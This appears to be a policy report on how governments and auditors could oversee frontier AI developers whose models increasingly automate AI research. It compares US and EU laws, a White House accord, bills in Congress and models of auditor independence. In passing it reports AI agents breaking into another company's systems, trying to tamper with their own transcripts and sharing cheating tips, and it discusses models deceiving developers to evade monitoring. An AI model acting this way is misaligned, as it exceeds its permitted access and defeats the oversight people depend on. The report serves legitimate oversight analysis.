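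The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, examined the reasoning behind the letter. It found empirical support for the claim that companies are moving towards full automation. The claims that automation poses serious risks and that an option to slow down is a good response rested more on qualitative argument. IFP still thought the risks were serious enough to justify preparing now.

### What 25 researchers said in private

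The interview study gives a fuller picture of opinion than the letter, though from a small group. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, three came from other parts of industry and two from non-profits. The interviewers promised anonymity and asked how AI might come to do AI research, what companies would do with such systems and what risks would follow.

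Twenty of the 25 people interviewed (80 percent) named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The share among all 182 people invited could be anywhere from 11 percent, if all 157 who didn't take part disagreed, to 97 percent, if they all agreed. The team found some participants by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion", and others through recommendations and personal contacts, so people who took the subject seriously were more likely to be invited. The researchers also sought out contrarians, and they don't claim to have found a consensus in the field.

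Sixteen of the 25 people interviewed expressed some scepticism about explosive growth in AI progress, and 20 ranked automated research among the worst risks, so at least 11 did both. The most common worry, raised in 18 interviews, was that faster research would amplify every other danger from AI.

Participants disagreed about red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. For example, a government might set the line at AI writing 90 percent of a company's code. A company could cross it by having AI write many trivial scripts, or stay below it while AI chose every important experiment. Participants also doubted that anyone could verify compliance without intrusive surveillance, and some feared that a line drawn too early would block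 useful work.

In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, an essay about the interviews, Field (2026) wrote that participants "universally agreed" on two priorities: public and government visibility into AI development, and the government's capacity to respond. The interview paper is more cautious, reporting that almost all participants favoured transparency measures and that five clearly preferred these to fixed thresholds, often without being asked directly. The study therefore supports compulsory reporting much better than it supports a power to halt research.

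### Would an authority make things better?

Even if all four premises were true, an authority could still do the job badly. The most practical doubt is that officials lack the skill. IFP describes US policymakers as poorly equipped to measure, understand or forecast research automation, and wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. Money would help, and an authority could also hire outside evaluators to do the analysis. METR had the skill to challenge Anthropic's February survey but had no right to the evidence. An authority that secures records and pays experts to read them needs less expertise of its own than one that has to judge frontier research.

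Developers also fear that inspectors would leak their methods. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's evidence, although its concern was publication, and METR's staff had already seen the material. Ten inspectors would add less than 0.2 percent to the roughly 5,600 people LinkedIn listed at Anthropic in July, and employees already take knowledge with them when they change jobs. That comparison understates the risk from inspectors, because only some employees know the most valuable secrets. An authority that held every company's secrets in one place would also be an attractive target for spies. It could reduce this danger by reading sensitive records on the company's premises and taking away only its conclusions. Chan and colleagues point out that nuclear and banking regulators already provide models for such close supervision.

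The possibility of abuse is harder to answer. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow down every company except one it favours. According to Nolan, in the two months before the open letter the Trump administration had restricted some frontier models and released others selectively, with few rules and little transparency. Export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

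Supporters of an authority can use the same events to argue that governments will intervene anyway, and that a law could at least limit the grounds for intervening and let companies appeal. But a government willing to ignore those limits would then have trained inspectors and a store of company records. The best protection is to separate the power to see records from the power to stop research, so that a government can have the first without the second. Leaving the companies alone is also risky. Six of the 25 interviewees worried that whoever automated research first could pull ahead of everyone else.

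### Is the risk overstated?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that recent gains come mostly from tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. Developers train models on these tasks by rewarding whatever leads to a correct answer. The gains therefore don't show that models are improving at everything else they would need to build their own successors. He cites an experiment in which agents were given research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they failed badly at choosing hypotheses and at recognising when to abandon a hopeless approach.

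This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of an explosion, including those from company leaders. In May 2026, Clark estimated a 60 percent chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Lermen (2026), who quotes him, cautions readers to keep in mind the commercial context of such statements.

The estimates on the other side depend on large assumptions too. Chan and colleagues use a quantity called r, which compares the growth in research labour with the growing difficulty of finding improvements, once AI does all the research:

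- If r is below 1, progress fades.
- If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate.
- If r is above 1, progress accelerates.

They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the research, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But shortages of data or computing power could slow it, and so could training runs that take months. The calculation also starts from full automation, which Salvaggio doubts will come soon.

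The argument for outside authority can hold even without an intelligence explosion, however. OpenAI's agents broke into another company while people still set the research priorities. METR has since found that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their former rate, and code and checkable experiments are a large part of building a model. Salvaggio objects that METR did not report which tests it used and that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. He is right that the public can't check the estimate, which is a reason to give outsiders more access.

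A related objection is that any rule written now will soon look misguided. One interviewee thought AI might pass a fixed capability threshold without much happening, in which case a ban would have blocked progress needlessly. This is a stronger objection to fixed capability limits than to a reporting duty, which would remain useful even if progress slowed. Waiting is also risky, because a government that starts designing rules during an emergency will probably write worse ones. IFP suggests choosing measures that would cost little, or bring other benefits, if the danger never arrives.

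### Disclosure, licensed auditors, a public authority or a halt

Disclosure is the least intrusive option. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to file standard reports on what limits the speed of their research, how much of it AI performs and how they oversee it, along with reports of internal incidents. Outsiders could then compare companies and notice when one stopped reporting. But someone still has to check the reports and act when a company refuses to file them. Disclosure alone can replace an authority only if companies can be trusted to report honestly.

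Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who co-wrote the comprehension-audit proposal, developed a different answer with Clark, called "regulatory markets". A government sets the results it wants and licenses private firms to achieve them. Each developer must hire one of these firms, and the government can withdraw the licence of any that does poor work. Private firms can pay the salaries that AI experts command and change their methods faster than a legislature can change a law. But a developer choosing its own regulator may look for a lenient one, so the government must still be able to catch bad regulators.

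Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works for OpenAI, has proposed a voluntary version. Developers could opt in to certification by a government-authorised private body in return for protection from some lawsuits over misuse of their models. This protection might attract careful companies without forcing anyone to take part. However, a company with something to hide could stay out, and the protection would weaken one of the few existing incentives to prevent harm to outsiders.

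A public authority could act against a company that refused to cooperate, and it wouldn't have to compete for clients. Its inspectors could examine a model before the company used it internally, or stay at the company during the research. But the authority would also carry the full risk of political abuse and need years to build up its staff. In practice, it might leave much of the detailed work to private auditors, which would combine the two approaches.

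Others think that monitoring AI systems is useless if nobody knows how to control them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose criticism of the open letter Mowshowitz quotes, compares AI to a bridge. If experts disagreed over whether the bridge had a 2 to 20 percent chance of disaster or one above 90 percent, officials would close it immediately. The comparison is persuasive only to people who believe the risks of AI are that large, and a halt would also delay medical and scientific advances. A halt would still require an authority, because a company that stopped would want proof that its competitors had stopped too, and somebody would have to inspect them.

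### A test for voluntary evaluation

The following questions can help decide whether invited evaluators are enough:

| Question | Voluntary evaluation may be enough if | Legal power is needed if |
|---|---|---|
| How bad could the harm be? | The company could pay for it | It could exceed everything the company owns |
| Who lets evaluators in? | Every frontier developer does, on similar terms | Even one refuses, or can end the access when it likes |
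| What can evaluators see? | The records they ask for, including those on internal models | Only what the company selects |
| Could a false or missing report come to light? | Yes, through records the company can't quietly change | No, because all the evidence is under the company's control |
| What happens after a bad finding? | The company fixes the problem, even at a real cost | It carries on, or stops only until a rival catches up |

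The questions about access and records help decide whether an authority should be able to demand evidence. A single answer in the right-hand column justifies that power if the possible harm is also too large for the company to cover. The power to stop research needs a stronger justification, because a mistake would do more harm. There must be good reason to think that a company would carry on after a serious warning, and that the authority could recognise such a warning.

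Anthropic gives outsiders fairly good access, as METR's autumn study showed, but it does so by agreement, and this gives no assurance about other developers. A legal power to demand records from every developer is justified if the worst harms are as large as many of Anthropic's own staff fear. The case for a power to stop research is less settled. OpenAI paused after the Hugging Face break-in, but nobody yet knows whether a developer would accept a much longer pause while its competitors kept going.

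## Finding the legal power to demand records and audits

Several authorities can demand some records of automated research from frontier developers, but none can yet demand all of them from every developer. How much each authority can get depends mostly on when a company's legal duties begin. If they begin at release, the company can use a model for research for months without having to give anyone records of that work. If they also cover internal deployment, the company has to account for the model while using it to help build its successor.

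Anthropic's "Model 2" is a good test case because the company does not plan to release it, so a law that applies only after release would never cover it.

### How internal models slip past the rules

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared the rules that the European Union, California and New York had adopted by January 2026, along with one bill in the US Congress. They found three gaps:

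- The rules may leave it unclear whether internal use counts.
- Companies assess a model at fixed moments, but an internal model can change every day.
- Regulators can't tell which internal models exist, what they can do or how a company uses them.

Kwon and Casper trace these gaps to product law, which assumes that a company finishes a product before anyone uses it. A new car has a launch date, but a research model may start out in one team's experiments and end up reviewing most of the company's code without ever being launched.

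Frequent small changes can go unreported because the company usually decides which ones are big enough to report. If it reports only improvements of 10 percent or more, ten successive improvements of 5 percent would make the model 63 percent better (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63) without triggering a report. A rule could prevent this by measuring improvement against the version the company last assessed instead of the previous version.

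A regulator may also need to know how much computing power went into a model before it can show that the law applies, but it can't demand that figure until it has shown this. This matters more for individual models than for the largest companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are widely known to train frontier models, but no outsider could have asked for Model 2's records by name until Anthropic mentioned it.

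### California: summaries, incidents and whistleblowers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which also have annual revenue above $500 million.

Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party. The public report that must accompany a new model is therefore not due until release. But large developers also have duties that cover internal use:

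- They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.
- They must review those assessments before they release a model or "use it extensively internally".
- Every three months, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of the risk from internal use.

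So California should receive a summary that covers Model 2, but the summary can leave out the test results and logs behind it. Kwon and Casper found no definition of "extensively" in the law and no mechanism for checking a summary independently. A company can also replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must state whether internal use was involved. The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

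- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

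This definition would leave out some incidents an overseer would want to know about. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so only the rule on deception seems relevant. The agents tried to tamper with their transcripts, but OpenAI could argue that this did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident in which agents swapped cheating tips on a German wiki would be even harder to fit into the definition.

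SB 53 has one useful rule about keeping records. A company may redact trade secrets and security details from the documents it has to publish, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years. The rule doesn't cover the raw experiments and agent logs that never went into such a document.

The law also protects whistleblowers, but only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A large developer must give these employees an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company and update them every month on its investigation. An engineer repairing a training run who notices an agent deleting its own logs may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a suspected breach of the law, but much dangerous behaviour by an AI system breaks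 no law.

Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes. The fine may still matter if it brings publicity or if several violations add up, but it is unlikely to deter a company that sees a large advantage in staying silent.

### New York: registration from January 2027

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its rules on internal use nearly match California's, including the quarterly summaries and the undefined word "extensively". Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

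New York gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. Large developers must also register with an office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew every two years. From the registrations, the office learns which companies to ask for information, but not which internal models they have.

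The Act has no whistleblower protections like those in SB 53. It also applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A popular chatbot clearly meets that test, but an internal model might not if the company trained it outside New York and only staff in San Francisco used it.

Neither state law requires an outside audit. California requires a large developer to explain how it uses third parties to assess risks, but the developer decides how much the third parties see.

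### Europe: stronger powers, with an uncertain reach

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator more power than either state law does. Since August 2, 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have had to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its maker must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

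The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, request access to source code, and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

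A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can comply. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. For models with systemic risk, the safety chapter asks for the following:

- **Documents.** The company writes a general safety framework and a detailed Model Report, which covers the model's abilities, its test results and the case for releasing it.
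- **Retention.** It keeps technical and safety documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and incident records for at least five years.
- **Outside evaluation.** It has qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed or an early search finds nobody qualified.
- **Incident reports.** It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

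A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would fit these categories better than California's, because a serious cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is hurt.

Whether all this covers internal research is less certain. Kwon and Casper argue that it often does:

> A company builds its model into a system for its own use → it has "put into service" that system → the model counts as placed on the market → the duties for general-purpose models apply

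The Act exempts systems that companies build and use solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think that using AI to speed up commercial model development shouldn't qualify, because its purpose is to make a product. This is a sensible reading, but the limits of the exemption remain untested.

The argument relies on Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, but the same recital makes an exception for a company's own model used in "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company could say that its research agents merely help its engineers, and a regulator could answer that the agents are essential because they write most of the code in the next commercial model. The regulator's answer gets stronger as automation increases, but a company that expects to lose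 can still use the dispute to delay.

Another problem is that Kwon and Casper's reading concerns systems put to use in the EU. If Anthropic used Model 2 only in the United States and never sold it, the AI Office would have little basis for demanding the model's file. The office would have a stronger basis once Anthropic sold a successor in Europe, because the code covers a model's whole life, including its development.

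Even if the Act applies, it isn't clear which documents regulators would get. The detailed Model Report is due when a company places a model on the market. For models that stay internal, Kwon and Casper therefore expect regulators to receive mainly the general framework. But if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, as they also argue, the Model Report should be due as well. The Commission could settle this by stating when a model used for AI research needs a Model Report.

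### Why Article 12 doesn't require research logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that they automatically record events throughout their lifetime. This looks like the rule an investigator of automated research would want. The EU has postponed the requirement to December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

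But whether a system counts as high-risk depends on what people use it for, not on its general abilities. The Act's list includes education, employment, essential services, border control and the courts, but not AI research. An agent that designs experiments for the next frontier model therefore won't have to keep logs, even though a simple program that ranks job applicants will.

A research agent could come under Article 12 if managers also used it to evaluate their staff, because employment is on the list of high-risk uses. The logs would then have to record events that help people spot risks in that use, and the company would have to keep them for at least six months. But the logs wouldn't have to show why the agent chose one training method over another, so Article 12 isn't a reliable way to get logs of AI research.

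### Washington's audit deadline

The US government has set a deadline for outside audits but has not passed a law to enforce it. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let federal experts check their most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The order explicitly rules out a mandatory approval process (The Decoder, *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*).

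A White House meeting in August produced another voluntary framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the government had not made it public. Outsiders therefore can't check whether companies follow it.

On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

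1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

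Because monitoring starts during training, the accord reaches work that a release-based law would miss. The accord gave no dates, but the White House published some in a statement on X on December 3, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee.

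The company must therefore hire an auditor a month before the standards are due. An auditor hired on December 31 may have no finished standards to test the company against, and might have to help write them. Stan also notes that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire a firm on time and still have no audit a year later.

A company would also face no legal penalty for missing the date. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but the White House announced no way to enforce it. The task force was sterner in October, when it told companies to report incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The administration can pressure a company in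 other ways, such as with the export controls it used on Anthropic's models, but such pressure gives an auditor no right to see a particular record.

The accord could still help. Six competitors have accepted that outsiders should check their controls, so it will be harder for any of them to argue that audits are impossible. The signatories also agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

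### Bills in Congress

None of the following bills is law. Trump opposes federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has warned against smothering innovation. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, when its current term ends, will have to be reintroduced.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, even for unreleased models. That is far more than California gets. But the main punishment for refusing is a ban on deployment, which the bill defines as giving someone access outside the developer's custody. The ban would not affect a model used only inside the company, such as Model 2. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a powerful internal model for years in breach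 of the bill, possibly without anyone finding out unless an employee spoke up.

The senators asked for a vote a year later, after AI agents had broken into outside systems. They wrote in their letter that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted the Great American AI Act in June 2026, which included audits twice a year. By September they were promoting a comprehensive bill called the Frontier Act. Twice-yearly audits would be much better than none, but automated research can change a lot in six months. Auditors visiting Anthropic in February and August 2026 would have found that the share of its research led by Claude had risen from almost nothing to about 26 percent. An audit schedule therefore needs a second trigger, such as a large rise in automation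 or a new internal model.

A compulsory federal test can also be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a framework that would have CAISI, the government's AI testing body, examine models before release. Under this framework, CAISI could not block a model, and a company could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. A staff shortage could therefore allow models to be released before their tests were finished. The institute also objected that the framework did not define terms such as "severe risk", although several duties in it depended on them.

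Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would go much further. According to a summary Khanna gave CNBC in September (described in Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*), a new federal agency would license the training of models as well as their deployment, so it would cover internal models from the start. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier developer and report directly to the agency. Employees who disabled logging, safeguards or shutdown controls would face criminal penalties.

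The bill would also ban models that recursively improve themselves until the government had safeguards in place and the agency approved the activity. The ban's effect would depend on how the law defines self-improvement. It would interrupt nothing today under Anthropic's narrow definition, but could halt much of the work at every leading company under a broad one like Amodei's. A court would need a more precise definition than the term itself provides.

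### The Institute for Progress's proposals

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written by Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) for the Institute for Progress, contains 23 recommendations, two of which concern transparency.

The first proposal is for frontier developers and industry bodies to publish information about trends and risks in research automation. Companies could do this immediately, and it would suit measures that are still changing, such as the share of research that AI leads. But each company could keep choosing flattering figures.

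They also ask Congress to require transparency about incidents, whistleblower protections, the specifications that describe how models should behave, and how companies manage the risks of automated research. The last requirement would fill a gap, because no US law in force singles out automated research. SB 53 covers it only as part of internal use in general. The recommendation would also give companies in every state the same duties, whereas the rules for an internal model can now depend on where staff use it.

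Fist and colleagues want to avoid creating "a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused", which helps explain why they start with disclosure.

### The rules side by side

| Measure and status | Who must act | Which records or checks | Who sees them | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | | | | |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Safety framework, quarterly risk summaries, incident reports | Public sees the framework; state officials get the rest | Yes, but mostly through summaries |
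| EU AI Act and code of practice | Makers of general-purpose models, with more duties for the most powerful | Technical documents, Model Reports, outside evaluations, incident reports | EU AI Office | Partly; the reach is untested |
| **Passed, not yet in effect** | | | | |
| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | Large frontier developers active in New York | As in California, plus registration | State officials; public sees the framework | Yes, if the model has a link to New York |
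| EU AI Act, Article 12 (2027 and 2028) | Makers of high-risk systems | Automatic event logs | The company; regulators on request | Only for high-risk uses, which don't include AI research |
| **Voluntary** | | | | |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Internal controls and an outside audit | A committee of the company's board | Yes, from training onwards |
| **Proposed** | | | | |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Developers of advanced AI | Code, training data and weights on request | Department of Energy | Yes, but the ban applies only at release |
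| Human Control Over AI Act | Frontier developers | Licences, audits and resident auditors | A new federal agency | Yes |

### Getting more from the laws that exist

California law could make some of these promises enforceable without action by Congress. SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek a penalty when a large developer fails to follow its own published framework. If a company wrote its promise to hire an auditor into that framework, with a completion date and a list of the records the auditor could see, breaking the promise could become a violation of state law. The company could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

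SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. This gives a company a reason to keep the evidence behind its risk reports, since it may need to show that a mistaken claim was reasonable when it was made. An assessor can ask the company for the evidence behind each claim.

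Lawsuits are another way to get records. Duball reports that a class action in California over the Hugging Face break-in accuses OpenAI of violating a state law on computer access and fraud. If the case goes far enough, a court can order OpenAI to hand over relevant emails, logs and test plans. A company that reasonably expects to be sued must also preserve such evidence, and courts can punish it for destroying records.

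But a lawsuit starts after something has gone wrong, and the plaintiffs can demand only what is relevant to their claim. A judge may also keep trade secrets confidential, so the public could learn little from documents that the lawyers have read in full. If an internal model does no visible damage, there may be nobody with a reason to sue.

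## Choosing the overseer and keeping it independent

When a law or lawsuit opens a company's files, the company often chooses who reads them. The signatories of the White House accord, for instance, will pick their own external auditors. Journalists tend to call such outsiders independent, as Scripps News did with METR in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But an evaluator that refuses a company's money may still need its permission to publish.

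### Six powers over an evaluator

A company can influence an evaluator by appointing it, paying it, setting its questions, controlling its access, blocking its report or dismissing it. An assessor can check the contract to see who holds each of these powers.

| Who... | Be wary if | A safer arrangement | What the safer arrangement costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| appoints the evaluator? | The company picks whoever it likes | An oversight authority assigns one from a list of qualified evaluators | The evaluator may not know the company's systems |
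| pays? | The company pays the evaluator directly | Companies pay into a common fund, which pays a fixed fee | Someone has to run the fund, and the fee may not attract the best people |
| sets the scope? | The company chooses the questions and can drop one | The evaluator chooses, and can add questions as evidence turns up | The work takes longer and uses more of the staff's time |
| grants access? | The company decides on each request | The contract lists the records and people the evaluator may see, and someone logs every refusal | More people learn the company's secrets |
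| may block publication? | The company can veto or rewrite the report | The company can remove only certain kinds of confidential information, and the evaluator can say so | Readers may guess some of the secrets, so the company may share less |
| can dismiss the evaluator? | The company can, at any time | Only an outside body can, for a stated reason, until a fixed term ends | The company may be stuck with a poor evaluator |

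A company needs only one of these powers to weaken a review. If it can veto the report, funding the work through donors does little to keep the review independent. An evaluator that is free to publish may still soften its wording if the company can decline to invite it back. That kind of dismissal is hard to spot because nobody has to announce it.

Most of the burden of oversight falls on the company, which gives up time and secrets. But having an authority appoint the overseer, though safer, can make the review itself worse, because an overseer who doesn't know the company may report honestly and still miss the problem.

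### The Gujarat trial

The best experimental evidence on this comes from factories in India. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan present it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator.

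The researchers took 473 factories and randomly moved about half of them to a new system for two years. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. A separate technical team went back to some of the factories and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

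Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot). The repeat measurements put the true share at 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as you would expect if someone had made them up so the factories would pass.

The new system made auditors 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is a modest fall compared with how widely the factories differ from one another. Most of the fall came from the worst polluters.

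Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more honestly for the factories in the new system but carried on as before for the clients who paid them. Since the auditors were the same, the improvement came from the terms of the job. This is a reason to doubt that hiring people of good character is enough to keep AI audits honest.

We can't tell from the trial which part of the system produced the effect, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together. An AI regulator that copied only the central fund might get an effect much smaller than the 80 percent.

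### How far the trial carries over to AI

AI risk has no standard unit of measurement, unlike factory chimney emissions, which a second team can measure again in milligrams. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing is premature, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies also rarely make safety claims that an auditor could clearly prove or disprove.

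Her objection is right about the overall level of risk. But a risk report also rests on smaller facts that a second team can check, such as how many people answered a survey question or how fast a benchmark score rose. In one such check, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one.

*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the evaluation company Apollo Research, proposes that developers first state their safety claims and that evaluators then try to verify or falsify them. This gives auditors more to check. Apollo is now testing four such claims at OpenAI. One is that models have not attempted to subvert their developer during internal use, which an evaluator can check against records of that use. Another, that strong tests fail to provoke subversion, is weaker because it depends on how hard the testers tried.

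The trial's effect on pollution may be harder to reproduce in AI auditing than its effect on honest reporting. Gujarat's regulator could order a factory to close over a bad pollution reading. An AI auditor who reports to a committee of the company's own board has no comparable power to back up the findings. Appointing and paying auditors independently might therefore make their reports more accurate without changing what the company does.

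Random assignment also requires enough organisations to choose from. If only two or three can assess a frontier developer, the company will already know them all and may have tried to hire some of their staff, so choosing among them at random changes little.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, in October 2018 and March 2019, are a warning about letting a company's own employees approve its work for the state. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply.

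The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane but delegated much of the checking to Boeing. Boeing employees known as authorised representatives examined designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans at first and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016.

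In *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator test, and judged the result "catastrophic". Official guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Authorised representatives at Boeing knew about the test but did not tell the FAA.

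The committee also obtained Boeing's 2016 survey of these representatives. Of those who replied, 39 percent perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. So Boeing had evidence of the problem two years before the first crash, but the public hadn't seen the survey.

In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA the power to approve the people who act on its behalf, and made it illegal for Boeing's managers to interfere with them. Congress kept delegation because the FAA doesn't have enough engineers to do without it.

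The internal safety teams that AI companies promised under the White House accord are in much the same position as Boeing's representatives, since the company decides their pay and promotion. Outside evaluators who work at a company's offices are more independent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team uses Anthropic's equipment and workspace, but METR still employs them, so Anthropic can't refuse them a promotion. They may still come to like Anthropic's staff, and they will certainly rely on them for explanations.

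An AI authority should worry most about the growth in delegation. A regulator with too few experts will be tempted to hand one more task back to the company each year, and each transfer will look reasonable.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

METR's agreements with AI companies have changed a good deal. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the organisation asked people not to say that it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude in its early pilots. It had worked under a nondisclosure agreement, with no right to report its findings outside the labs and no formal expectation that they would affect a release. The later terms look like this:

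| Work for Anthropic in 2026 | What Anthropic could do | What METR could do |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the February report on automated research | Veto the review or redact it | Say that the review was under way, and say if Anthropic had redacted anything |
| Tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Review and edit METR's summary | Sign off on the final text |
| Review of the August report on misalignment, October | Veto the review or redact any part | State that Anthropic had redacted nothing |
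| Acceleration study and review of the August report on automated research, November | Redact anything non-public, and decline requests | Say that Anthropic had redacted something, and whether a finding depended on it |

The right to announce the spring review made the veto less dangerous. If Anthropic had blocked publication, readers would not have seen METR's criticisms, but they would have noticed that the promised review had not appeared. METR described the veto as part of a pilot and said it aimed to limit future publication review to redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues still worked under a veto in October because their engagement began before Anthropic announced its new approach to evaluators.

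METR's disclosure rights in November follow a statement of its approach to risk assessment that it published on October 14, 2026. The acceleration study also has a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

Anthropic could have blocked the spring review entirely, but it redacted nothing. It removed most of the strongest evidence from the November study, for which METR's terms mention only redaction, probably because METR saw far more sensitive material the second time. Better access can therefore lead to more redactions, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of an evaluator's independence.

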